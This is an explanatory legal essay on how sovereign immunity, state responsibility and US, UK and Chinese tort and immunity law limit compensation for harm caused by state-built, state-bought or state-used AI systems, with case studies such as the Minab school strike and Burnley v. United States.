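# Sovereign immunity and state responsibility for AI harm

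## What it means for a state to be judgment-proof

Sovereign immunity protects a state from lawsuits it has not consented to, whether in its own courts or another state's. State responsibility is the branch of international law on what follows when a state breaches an obligation it owes, including the duty to repair the harm. ("State" here means a country as a legal person; Florida is a "US state".) These rules govern most of what happens after an artificial intelligence (AI) system that a state built, bought or failed to restrain injures people. They affect whether victims get compensation and whether the prospect of paying it makes governments more careful to avoid accidents.

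A party is judgment-proof if the threat of damages does not restrain it. Some writers reserve the term for people with no assets. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) applies it to anyone who could not pay in full what a court might award, and analyzes how such a party behaves.

### A firm can lose only what it has

Take a firm with $10 million in assets, running a plant that could cause $100 million of harm. Suppose the chance of an accident is 2% a year, and a safety system costing $150,000 a year would cut it to 1%. The system prevents $1 million of expected harm a year, so the firm ought to buy it. But the firm cannot lose more than $10 million, however bad the accident. On its own books the system saves 1% of $10 million, which is $100,000, and costs $150,000. The firm does without. (Shavell's own injurer has $30,000 and treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat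 one of $30,000.)

The same ceiling also distorts the decision whether to run the plant. Suppose the plant earns $400,000 a year. Even with the safety system, it causes $1 million of expected harm, so it should not run. But the firm expects to pay out only $200,000 a year if it runs the plant without the system, and it keeps the other $200,000.

Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The efficient level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A firm that is indifferent to risk and whose assets are worth less than the harm minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. When *y* is a tenth of *h*, the firm spends another dollar on care only if that dollar prevents at least ten dollars of expected harm. If its assets are low enough, it takes no care at all.

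Those figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so installing the safety system eliminates its expected liability instead of halving it. This saves the firm 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, which is enough for it to buy the system. Shavell concluded that the problem is milder under negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, found that this advantage can disappear if a careless firm can prove that the accident would have happened even with the safety system. The firm then owes money only for the accidents that the system would have prevented, which in this example is half of them. The saving drops back to $100,000, and the firm no longer buys the system.

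Shavell considered the possible remedies: compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for parent companies and employers, safety regulation, and prison. Each needs an authority above the injurer that can impose it. A government can do this to a firm, but nobody can do it to a government, except to the extent that the government has bound itself by a constitution or a treaty.

### A state is rich but hard to reach

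A large state can usually afford to pay a judgment, since it can tax and borrow, and $100 million is a small item in its budget. The exception is existential risks. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that governments indemnify AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers, but concedes in a footnote that governments are themselves judgment-proof against these risks. After an existential catastrophe, there may be no treasury to pay damages and nobody to collect them.

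Short of that, a state looks less like Shavell's firm than like a defendant who never comes to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" and insist on the difference, because the two weaken incentives in different ways. Lack of assets puts a ceiling on what the injurer pays, whereas escape from court works as a discount. A defendant whom victims reach one time in twenty will price a $100 million harm at $5 million and a $10 billion harm at $500 million; the firm with $10 million prices both at $10 million. Their model concerns private injurers, but the discount describes a sovereign state rather well, and it leaves the state some reason to fear a large disaster more than a small one. (Whether the odds stay at one in twenty when the claim is for $10 billion is another matter. The state may fight harder, and so may the victims' government.)

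A government can also limit its own liability by law. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite a 1982 Florida case in which 65 homeowners together could recover no more than $100,000 from a government defendant, because a statute capped awards for a single incident.

"Hard to reach" covers several obstacles, and they have different causes and different cures. A state may be judgment-proof in any of four senses:

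1. Nobody can sue it. No court will hear the case, usually because of immunity.
2. No tribunal finds it liable. A forum exists, but the victims cannot show that the conduct was the state's, or that it broke a rule, or that it caused the harm.
3. It does not pay. The victims win an award, and the state ignores it or keeps its property out of their reach.
4. Paying does not move those who decide. Money leaves the treasury, and the officials who run the AI programme carry on as before.

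The effects of the obstacles multiply. If each of the first three stops half of the sound claims that reach it, one in eight ends in payment. If the people who decide then feel only half the force of that payment, the deterrent is a sixteenth of the harm. The fourth obstacle doesn't reduce what victims receive, but it weakens deterrence, so a state may compensate people generously and still behave like Shavell's firm. Weil (2024) wants liability at the centre of AI governance, but calls it a weak tool against governments in *The limits of liability*.

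### Four routes from a state to the harm

A state can contribute to AI harm in four ways. Its armed forces or intelligence services may operate the system, a state-run laboratory may build it, or a contractor may build or operate it on the state's behalf. The state may also fail to regulate a private laboratory on its territory that builds and operates the system on its own account.

Attribution, the question of whose conduct counts as the state's, differs for each. The rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001 and which states and courts largely accept as customary law. Under Article 2, as reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct, "an action or omission",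 is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

AI harm is easiest to attribute to a state when its military causes it. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's own, whatever the organ's function. Under Article 7, this is true even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. If an air force ignores its government's limits on an autonomous weapon, for example, its conduct is still attributed to the state.

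A state laboratory also falls under Article 4 if domestic law makes it an organ of the state. If it is a separate entity, Article 5 covers it only when the law empowers it to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity. Training a model is not obviously an exercise of governmental authority. Article 8 is the usual basis for attributing a contractor's conduct to the state. It applies if the contractor was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. A purchase order alone probably does not meet this test.

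An independent private laboratory's conduct is not attributed to the state unless the state later adopts it as its own (Article 11). Victims can instead complain of the state's omission, but an omission is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act. The most likely duty is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable measures to prevent harm to other states. A state can meet this duty even if harm occurs. The International Law Commission (2001) adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities alongside its articles on responsibility. According to the commentary in its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), states must require prior authorisation and an impact assessment before allowing activities that risk significant cross-border harm, and must monitor the impact as appropriate.

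How much each route matters depends on how far governments build, fund, buy or direct the most capable ("frontier") systems. Private companies still do most of the building. Weil (August 2024) treated nationalisation of the major laboratories as possible as the technology grows more powerful, and government use of AI as a problem whoever owns the laboratories. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes an international order increasingly shaped by arms-race dynamics, and lists miscalculation in AI-assisted nuclear command systems among the possible cross-border harms. For now, the contractor and the unregulated private laboratory are the main routes where frontier models are being developed, but the state's own forces and agencies matter at least as much where the models are used.

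### Immunity closes a court and leaves responsibility standing

Immunity determines whether a particular court may hear a case against a state, while responsibility concerns whether the state did wrong and owes reparation. A state can therefore be clearly responsible for a harm and still be fully immune.

Germany was in roughly that position in *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), a case it brought against Italy at the International Court of Justice. Italian courts had let victims of Nazi war crimes, including deportation and forced labour, sue Germany for damages, and Germany complained that this violated its immunity. Nobody disputed that the wartime acts were illegal. Italy argued, among other things, that crimes this grave remove immunity, and that its courts were the last resort for people whom nobody had compensated.

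The judges rejected both arguments. Immunity protects a state from the trial itself as well as from an adverse judgment, so a court has to rule on immunity before it establishes any facts. If immunity depended on whether the state had committed grave crimes, a court would have to try the case before deciding whether it had the power to do so. If an allegation were enough, any skilled lawyer could get around immunity by alleging such crimes. The judges also rejected the last-resort argument because they found nothing in the practice of states that makes immunity conditional on the victims having another remedy.

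The ruling was especially hard on Italian military internees. Germany had excluded most of them from its compensation scheme on the ground that prisoners of war have no claim to payment for forced labour, although the Nazi authorities had refused to treat them as prisoners of war. The judges recorded their "surprise — and regret" but upheld Germany's immunity. They reasoned that the duty to make reparation exists independently of the means of giving effect to it, and that their ruling did not affect whatever responsibility Germany still bore. They suggested that the German and Italian governments negotiate.

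So a victim who can no longer sue in court must depend on her own government, which may or may not take up her claim. This can help, since governments have often settled post-war claims through lump-sum payments to one another, but she may personally receive nothing. The judges could not see why individuals should be entitled to sue the state that had paid such a sum just because their own government had spent it on rebuilding the country instead of compensating them.

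Immunity from execution, which protects a state's property from seizure, is separate from immunity from suit, so victims can win a judgment against a state and still collect nothing. The International Court of Justice held that a lawful judgment against a foreign state does not by itself permit the seizure of that state's property, and that a state that waives its immunity from suit does not thereby waive its immunity from execution.

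### Responsibility for a breach, liability for a risk

State responsibility requires a breach of an international obligation. Suppose a state laboratory trains a model lawfully and with every reasonable precaution, but the model disables a power station in a neighbouring country. Even if the neighbour can prove the damage and its source, the law of responsibility gives it no compensation unless it can also show that the laboratory's state breached an obligation. International liability, a duty to compensate for harm caused by lawful activity, would fill that gap, but it normally requires a treaty.

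The Commission deliberately kept responsibility and liability separate. Pemmaraju, its special rapporteur on liability from 1997 to 2006, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that it had worked on responsibility since 1955 and opened a separate topic in 1978 for acts that international law does not prohibit. Roberto Ago, the rapporteur on responsibility, had argued that liability for risk rests on an entirely different basis.

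Agreement on that basis proved difficult. Julio Barbosa, who took over the liability topic in 1985, initially relied on strict liability for the state itself. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful. By the mid-1990s he had divided liability, so that the state would be liable for failures of due diligence and the operator of the activity would pay even without fault. Developing countries also worried that a host state may have neither the knowledge nor the control to manage the risks a foreign company creates on its territory. Their usual example was the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where the American company Union Carbide controlled the plant. A small country that hosts a foreign AI laboratory's data centre could raise a similar objection.

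The 2006 draft principles largely keep to the split. They are non-binding, place liability primarily on the operator without requiring proof of fault, and leave the state's own duties of prevention intact. The International Law Commission surveyed existing schemes and found that states had accepted liability of their own essentially only for activities in outer space, under the 1972 Space Liability Convention. The principles cover only activities that risk significant cross-border harm "through their physical consequences". They might cover the disabled power station, but probably not savings that a model wiped out on a foreign stock exchange.

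Shavell's model explains why the choice between the two bases matters for states racing to build AI. Under a negligence rule, an injurer who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The injurer therefore has a reason to be careful but no financial reason to ask whether the activity is worth the remaining risk. Strict liability makes the injurer pay for those accidents too. Due diligence between states resembles the negligence rule. It can push a government to run its AI programme more carefully, but it gives the government no financial reason to reconsider running one.

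## Suing a government in its own courts, and the companies that work for it

For most of American history, nobody could sue the federal government for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence). An injured person had to ask Congress for a private law granting compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946 waived the government's immunity for some torts, but the immunity that remains covers most of the ways the United States might cause serious AI harm.

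### What the waiver covers

A claimant must first file with the responsible agency, within two years, and can go to a federal court if the agency denies the claim or does not decide it within six months. A judge tries the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The claimant must show that a government employee, acting within the scope of the job, did something "negligent or wrongful", and that a private person who did the same would owe damages under the law of the place where it happened, usually the law of a US state.

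Suppose a veterans' hospital in Ohio uses an AI model to sort emergency room patients. The model marks a man with a heart attack as non-urgent, and he dies. A private hospital whose staff relied carelessly on the model would owe his family damages under Ohio law, so the United States probably does too. But the family must show that a federal employee was careless in choosing the model, setting it up, or following its output when a competent nurse would have overruled it. The model itself doesn't count as an employee, and neither does the company that supplied it, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes contractors.

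The private-person test is harder to meet when the complaint is that the government failed to regulate, because a private person normally has no duty to stop somebody else's laboratory from doing something dangerous. There are exceptions. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a lighthouse whose light the Coast Guard had let fail, reasoning that anyone who offers a warning light and leads sailors to rely on it must keep it working. By that logic, an agency that certified AI models as safe might owe a duty to the people who relied on the certificate, though an agency that never examined the models probably would not.

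### Texas City

The case that fixed the FTCA's limits arose from a disaster in the port of Texas City, Texas. On 16 April 1947 a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertiliser caught fire aboard the French ship *Grandcamp* and exploded about an hour later. A second ship with the same cargo blew up that night. More than 560 people died and about 3,000 were injured. The fertiliser came from a federal programme to feed occupied countries after the war. Contractors had made it to Army specifications in government-owned plants.

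About 300 claims followed, totalling $200 million. The courts tried one test case, over the death of Henry Dalehite. The trial judge found negligence in the export programme as a whole, in the way the plants made and bagged the fertiliser, and in the Coast Guard's failure to supervise the loading. He awarded $75,000. An appeals court reversed his decision, and in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by four to three.

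The majority relied on the FTCA's exception for discretionary functions, which preserves immunity for official judgment "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Officials had weighed safety against cost and output when deciding, for instance, how hot the fertiliser could be when bagged. The majority held that they made these decisions at a "planning rather than operational level". Justice Jackson wrote for the dissenters that the old maxim that the King can do no wrong now read "The King can do only little wrongs."

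Congress eventually passed a relief law in 1955 to pay the families money that no court could have ordered. They had waited eight years or more. By 1957 the government had made 1,394 awards worth nearly $17 million. The awards averaged about $12,000 and totaled less than a tenth of the sum sought in the lawsuits, although the two groups of claims do not match exactly.

### No liability without fault

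As a fallback, the Dalehite claimants argued that ammonium nitrate is so dangerous that whoever puts it into circulation should pay for the damage, however careful they were. The Court rejected this because the FTCA requires a negligent or wrongful act, and absolute liability applies without one.

*Laird v. Nelms* (1972) confirmed the rule. The owners of a house in North Carolina claimed that a sonic boom from military aircraft on a training flight had damaged it. They could not show that anyone had planned or flown the mission carelessly, so their case depended on the argument that supersonic flight, like blasting, is "ultrahazardous" and that whoever chooses to do it is liable for the damage, even if they were careful. The Court held, by six votes to two, that the United States had never consented to that kind of liability.

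This matters for AI because the best-known proposal for AI liability is a form of strict liability. Weil would have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. If a US state adopted that rule, it would apply to private laboratories there but not to federal ones. If a company and a federal laboratory trained the same model with the same precautions, and each model shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could recover from the company without proving negligence but would have to prove it to recover from the government. Weil also wants punitive damages for conduct that risked an uninsurable catastrophe, and the FTCA excludes those as well. A government worried about such a law could avoid much of it by doing the riskiest work itself.

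### When an official's mistake counts as policy

In later cases, including *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court replaced the contrast between planning and operations with a two-step test. A court must first ask whether the employee had any choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action and the employee did something else, there was no discretion to protect. If the employee did have a choice, the court then asks whether it was the kind that rests on public policy, meaning a balance of social, economic or political considerations. In *Berkovitz*, a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine that federal agencies had licensed and released. The family's suit could proceed because they alleged that regulators had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required.

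*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the policy step much easier for the government. A shareholder claimed $100 million from regulators who had involved themselves in the daily running of a failing Texas savings bank. The Court held that day-to-day decisions can be policy decisions too. Where the rules leave room for discretion, courts presume that officials used it for policy reasons. The decision only has to be open to policy analysis, whether or not the official actually thought about policy. The Court's example of an unprotected choice was bad driving by an official on the way to a meeting.

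Most government decisions about AI would easily pass this test. Choosing which model to buy, how much testing to demand and how many staff should check its output all involve trading safety against cost and speed, as the choice of bagging temperature did at Texas City. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the word "appropriate" leaves plenty of discretion. If a rule instead required a specific safety check before each software update, a unit that skipped it would fall outside the exception, because the rule left it no choice. So an agency that writes precise safety rules for its AI exposes itself to more lawsuits than one that writes vague rules.

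Plain carelessness is in between. In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), a federal appeals court reasoned that a prison inspector who failed to notice a frayed cable out of laziness had made no policy choice at all. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), FBI agents had raided the wrong house in Atlanta after the agent in charge relied on a satellite navigation device. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether the discretionary function exception applied. An official who accepts a wrong answer from an AI system could present much the same problem. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, calls the exception broadly applied and rather unpredictable, and reports that courts have extended it even to the field-testing of Agent Orange, the herbicide used in Vietnam. (A version of it also protects foreign states in American courts.)

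### War, foreign soil and soldiers

Three more rules exclude most military harm from the FTCA. The best known bars claims arising from "the combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". *Koohi v. United States*, a 1992 appeals court decision, applied it to claims over an Iranian airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking aircraft, killing all 290 people aboard. Congress had not declared war, but according to Just Security, the judges thought it enough that American forces were engaged in "an organized series of hostile encounters on a significant scale" with another country's military. The victims' relatives also sued companies that built Aegis, the cruiser's automated air-defence system, and lost that claim too.

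The FTCA also excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". Lawyers used to avoid this exclusion by arguing that a careless decision in a Washington office had caused the injury abroad. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), holding that the exclusion depends on where the injury occurred. If a federal agency in Maryland trains a model that cuts the power in Ottawa, Canadians harmed by the outage there cannot sue under the FTCA, however negligent the agency was.

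Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), members of the armed forces cannot sue the federal government for injuries that arise from their service. A soldier injured by a malfunctioning American drone can claim military benefits but not damages from the United States.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed 156 people, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. (Other counts differ. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that independent investigators found 157 dead, including 123 children.)

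Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, published in March, describes the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry into the error. The school building once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 somebody fenced it off, opened public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as military. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly drew up the coordinates from that label without checking it against current images. The missiles were Tomahawks, which no other country in the war is known to operate.

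The campaign as a whole used AI. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials told reporters that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's targeting program, the Maven Smart System, to pick priority targets and the weapons to use on them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he does not know whether the military used Claude for this strike.

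Reports disagree about what AI contributed to the choice of this particular building. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from old information. Officials also told reporters in March that an AI error was unlikely. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two failures: a missed note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and computer systems that did not share information. O'Connor summarises other press reports that blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence but turned it into strikes faster, leaving less time to verify it. That seems the most plausible reading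 of the public evidence, though it describes the campaign better than it explains this single strike. The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reports, but the Pentagon had still not published them in late November.

The answer hardly matters to a lawsuit against the United States, because either of two exceptions in the FTCA would defeat the claim. The families suffered their loss in a foreign country, and under *Sosa* it is irrelevant that the faulty label was in an American database. The strike was also a combatant activity in a war much larger than the skirmishes in *Koohi*. The families might have overcome a third exception, for discretionary functions, but they would need to overcome all three. On that third exception, they could have argued that American targeting doctrine left the officers no choice, since it requires current target data and a review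 of all available intelligence, as Just Security points out.

Suing the officers by name does not help. Under a 1988 amendment to the FTCA, the United States replaces an employee who acted within the scope of the job as the defendant, and the claim then fails on the same exceptions. The exceptions also apply however serious the wrong. In September a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in the town of Lamerd, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Just Security had argued in March that the known facts pointed to negligence, which is not enough for a war crime. The families cannot sue under the FTCA whichever view is right.

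That leaves voluntary payment. The Foreign Claims Act of 1942 lets the armed forces compensate people abroad for things like traffic accidents and damage on exercises, but it excludes most harm from combat. For combat harm, a state can make ex gratia payments without admitting a legal duty to pay. A 2019 law authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on them for civilians harmed by American forces. If a full year's allowance went to Minab, it would come to about $19,000 per death. The law also requires a local commander to find that the recipient is friendly to the United States, which is difficult to apply in a country that American forces are bombing.

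The Pentagon has made such offers after admitting mistakes. In 2021 it said it would pay the relatives of ten civilians it had killed in a drone strike in Kabul. It has made no comparable admission over Minab, and Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) says that the administration had cut the military's programmes for reducing civilian harm the year before. Congress could pass a special law, as it did for Texas City. So far, the Senate Armed Services Committee has voted only to limit the defence secretary's travel money until he releases the investigation. Iran has also demanded reparations, but that is a claim between governments.

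### A missile strike at sea

The FTCA does not govern harm on the high seas, so a suit over a strike on a boat can get further in court than one over a strike on a school. *Burnley v. United States* is the current test case. On 14 October 2025 an American missile hit a boat travelling from Venezuela to Trinidad and reportedly killed all six people aboard. It was one of 36 such strikes, which the administration defends as part of an armed conflict with drug cartels. The mother of one victim, Chad Joseph, and the sister of another, Rishi Samaroo, sued in Massachusetts in January 2026. They say the men had been fishing and doing farm work and were on their way home.

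The families' claims rest on the Death on the High Seas Act and the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over certain violations of international law. Neither waives the government's immunity, so the families also rely on the Suits in Admiralty Act of 1920, which allows a maritime claim against the United States where a private shipowner would face one. Courts long ago applied that Act to a Navy jet that accidentally fired a missile and destroyed a ship, according to Just Security. The Act contains no exception for discretionary functions or combat, but several appeals courts, including the one that covers Massachusetts, have read the discretionary function exception into it, and the government may ask for the combat exception too. On the combat exception, the families have a better argument than the relatives in *Koohi*, because a speedboat is not "the military forces of another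 nation".

Plaintiffs also have to persuade the judge that a court can decide the case. Under the political question doctrine, judges refuse to decide matters that the constitution leaves to Congress and the president. One appeals court used the doctrine to refuse a suit over the bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory. Another used it to refuse a suit over a hostage whom the Navy killed on a hijacked fishing boat while fighting pirates. The *Koohi* judges, by contrast, thought a court could decide the airliner case and dismissed it on immunity alone.

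The U.S. government's first reply, *United States' Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026), avoided most of this. It argues that the 1920 law allows suits only in the district where a plaintiff lives or where the vessel or cargo is. The plaintiffs live in Trinidad and Tobago and do not blame a vessel, so on this reading they cannot sue in any U.S. court. A related law on public vessels does let foreigners sue in any district, provided their own country would let Americans bring a similar claim. The government adds that only the legal representative of a dead person's estate can sue under the Death on the High Seas Act, and neither woman was one yet. It also argues that this Act displaces the claim under the Alien Tort Statute.

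Nobody has ruled on these points. The plaintiffs amended their complaint in June, which ended the motion. On 9 July the judge paused the case until courts in Trinidad and Tobago finish dealing with the two estates. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Burnley v. United States* showed the pause still in force in mid-November 2026. When the pause ends, the plaintiffs will file a new complaint and the government will move to dismiss it. If the government's argument about districts succeeds, a foreigner living abroad will have no claim under the 1920 law when an American drone sinks the wrong boat, unless a vessel or cargo involved is in an American district.

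### Suing the contractor instead

A company that sells AI to the government has no sovereign immunity of its own. It can sometimes rely on a defence derived from the government's, but the Supreme Court narrowed that defence in April 2026.

The defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned when his helicopter crashed and he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract had called for one that opened outward. The manufacturer could not obey both the contract and a US state's tort law, so the Court held that the tort law did not apply. The defence is available only if the United States approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the United States about the dangers the specifications involved.

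Some lower courts extended this to bar any suit against a wartime contractor over its part in combat operations under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed orders. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram air base in Afghanistan, blew himself up there and killed five people. The Army had approved his hiring although it knew of his Taliban past. Its investigation nonetheless blamed mainly Fluor, which had let him borrow tools he did not need and had left him unescorted for nearly an hour, although its contract required constant watch. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted the bomber and was permanently injured, could not sue the Army, so he sued Fluor under South Carolina law.

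Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the suit challenges. He added that even if the FTCA's combat exception can shield contractors, it does so only if "the challenged action can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". Justice Alito, dissenting, predicted that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army for letting Nayeb in, and that a jury would end up judging military decisions. His concern is fair, and the problem will be harder to avoid with AI, where the supplier's model and the officer's judgment are both part of the same decision. The ruling only allows Hencely's case to continue, and he still has to prove it.

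Suppose the Air Force orders a targeting model and, to save time, specifies that it must display results without a confidence score. The supplier warns that operators will trust weak matches, but the Air Force insists, and the supplier follows its instructions. A victim who sues over the missing score is challenging the Air Force's decision, so the supplier should be safe.

But few AI contracts will be that specific. The majority in *Hencely* repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government buys an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The maker can still be held liable for leaving out a safety feature. Makers generally have no defence for off-the-shelf equipment either. Most military AI probably resembles the air conditioner, because the customer asks for a level of accuracy and the supplier chooses the training data and method. Nobody can approve "precise specifications"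 for billions of learned parameters. If the model has a flaw that neither side asked for or knew about, the supplier may well have no *Boyle* defence, even though it did everything its contract required.

A supplier that departed from its instructions is in an even weaker position. If the contract required a warning whenever target data were more than a year old, and the company switched the warning off, its case is like Fluor's, and the fact that the harm happened in a war zone will not protect it from suit.

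The Minab families could in principle sue a supplier, but their chances would depend on disputed facts. If the software displayed a label exactly as the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied it, the mistake was the military's and the claim would probably fail. If the software lost the analyst's note because a company had built it carelessly or contrary to its contract, *Hencely* would help them. They would still have to prove, possibly under Iranian law, that the software caused the strike. For that they would need evidence that the government holds and can withhold as a state secret. In 2010 the government persuaded a federal appeals court on that ground to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, which had allegedly planned flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners.

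Congress can change these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) lists the options, from leaving the issue to the courts to passing a statute that overrides *Hencely*. One precedent is the law on atomic weapons tests, which redirects claims against the contractors to the government.

### Who pays the contractor's bill

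A contractor that loses in court may be able to recover the cost from the government. A 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, lets the Pentagon and some other agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" beyond what its insurance pays. The standard clause covers ordinary negligence but not wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers. An AI supplier with such a clause could lose a case like Hencely's and have the government reimburse it, so the victims would receive public money that they could not have won by suing the government directly.

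A government indemnity makes compensation more likely but weakens the supplier's incentive to take care. The firm in Shavell's model underinvests in safety because it cannot lose more than it owns, and a full indemnity protects even those assets. An agency could correct for this by supervising the supplier closely, if it has the staff and wants to. Trout's proposal that governments indemnify AI developers against the largest disasters has the same problem.

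Without an express promise of reimbursement from the government, a contractor has to cover its own liability. The companies that made Agent Orange followed the government's specifications, some of them under compulsory wartime orders. In 1984 they settled with sick veterans for $180 million, and two of the companies asked the United States to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court found no implied promise to do so. Together, *Hencely* and *Hercules* give an AI company good reason to ask for an indemnity clause, or to charge more if the government refuses.

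### Britain and China

The United Kingdom waived its immunity in the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, a year after the United States and on broader terms. The Crown is liable for the torts of its servants much as a private employer would be. It also owes the ordinary duties of anyone who owns or controls property, so it is probably strictly liable in some cases. No statute protects discretionary functions in general, so when a claim challenges a policy decision, judges ask whether the government owed the claimant a duty of care. British soldiers can also sue. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court let a dead soldier's widow and two injured survivors go to trial over friendly fire on a tank, which they blamed on missing identification equipment. The court confined combat immunity to decisions in or close to battle, so a claim that the ministry bought an unsafe AI system might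 survive where one against the Pentagon would not. Foreigners are worse off. In 2017 the same court held that people whom British forces had detained in Iraq and Afghanistan could not bring tort claims over acts of state policy abroad. A 2021 law also bars most injury claims from overseas operations after six years.

China's State Compensation Law, in force since 1995, covers listed wrongs by administrative, police and judicial bodies. The victim applies first to the body that caused the harm and can go to court if it refuses. If police detained a man because a face-recognition system misidentified him, he could claim a fixed amount for each day of unlawful detention. For a death, the total is twenty times the average annual wage. The law has no chapter on the armed forces, and a separate statute bars courts from hearing administrative suits over acts of state in national defence and foreign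 affairs. Foreigners can claim for harm within China if their own country gives Chinese citizens the same right. Someone injured abroad by a Chinese military AI system would have to look for a court outside China.

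## Suing a foreign state and collecting the judgment

A court outside China would presume that the Chinese state is immune, and the victim could proceed only if her case fell within an exception. If she won, separate rules would still protect most of the state's property from seizure.

### From absolute to restrictive immunity

Until the early twentieth century, most courts followed the doctrine of absolute immunity and refused to hear any suit against a foreign state without its consent. An injured person had to ask her own government to take up the complaint diplomatically. The doctrine became awkward once governments went into business. A merchant who sold coal could sue a private shipping line over an unpaid bill, but not a state-owned one.

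After the First World War, courts in many countries adopted restrictive immunity, which protects a state's sovereign acts, such as policing or waging war, but not its commercial ones. The US State Department adopted this theory in 1952, as Keitner recounts in *Statutory Copy-Pasting in the Law of Sovereign Immunity* (2025), and Congress wrote it into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) in 1976. Britain passed a similar statute in 1978. China retained absolute immunity until its Foreign State Immunity Law took effect on 1 January 2024.

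The restrictive theory of immunity suits claims over unpaid bills better than claims over AI harm. Much of what people fear from a state's AI programme involves weapons, espionage or policing, which are sovereign acts. Victims of those acts have to rely on exceptions that legislatures wrote for other situations, such as traffic accidents involving embassy cars.

### Commercial activity

The FSIA lifts immunity for claims about a foreign state's commercial activity if the activity involves an act in the United States or an act abroad that "causes a direct effect in the United States".

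The Supreme Court explained the test in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992). In 1986 Argentina ran short of dollars and postponed payment on some government bonds. Two Panamanian companies and a Swiss bank, which held $1.3 million of the bonds and had asked for payment in New York, sued there. Argentina argued that it had issued the bonds to stabilise its currency, which only a government would do. The Court held that the reason was irrelevant. A state acts commercially when it behaves "in the manner of a private player" in a market, and private companies issue bonds too. Money due in New York did not arrive, and the Court held that this was a direct effect in the United States because it followed immediately from Argentina's decision to postpone payment.

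A state-owned company that sells a medical AI model to clinics in Texas easily meets this test, whether its government founded it for profit or for prestige. If the state directly owns most of the shares, the FSIA treats the company as an "agency or instrumentality" of the state, and the company is immune unless an exception applies. A subsidiary that the state owns only through another company is normally treated as a private defendant and has no immunity.

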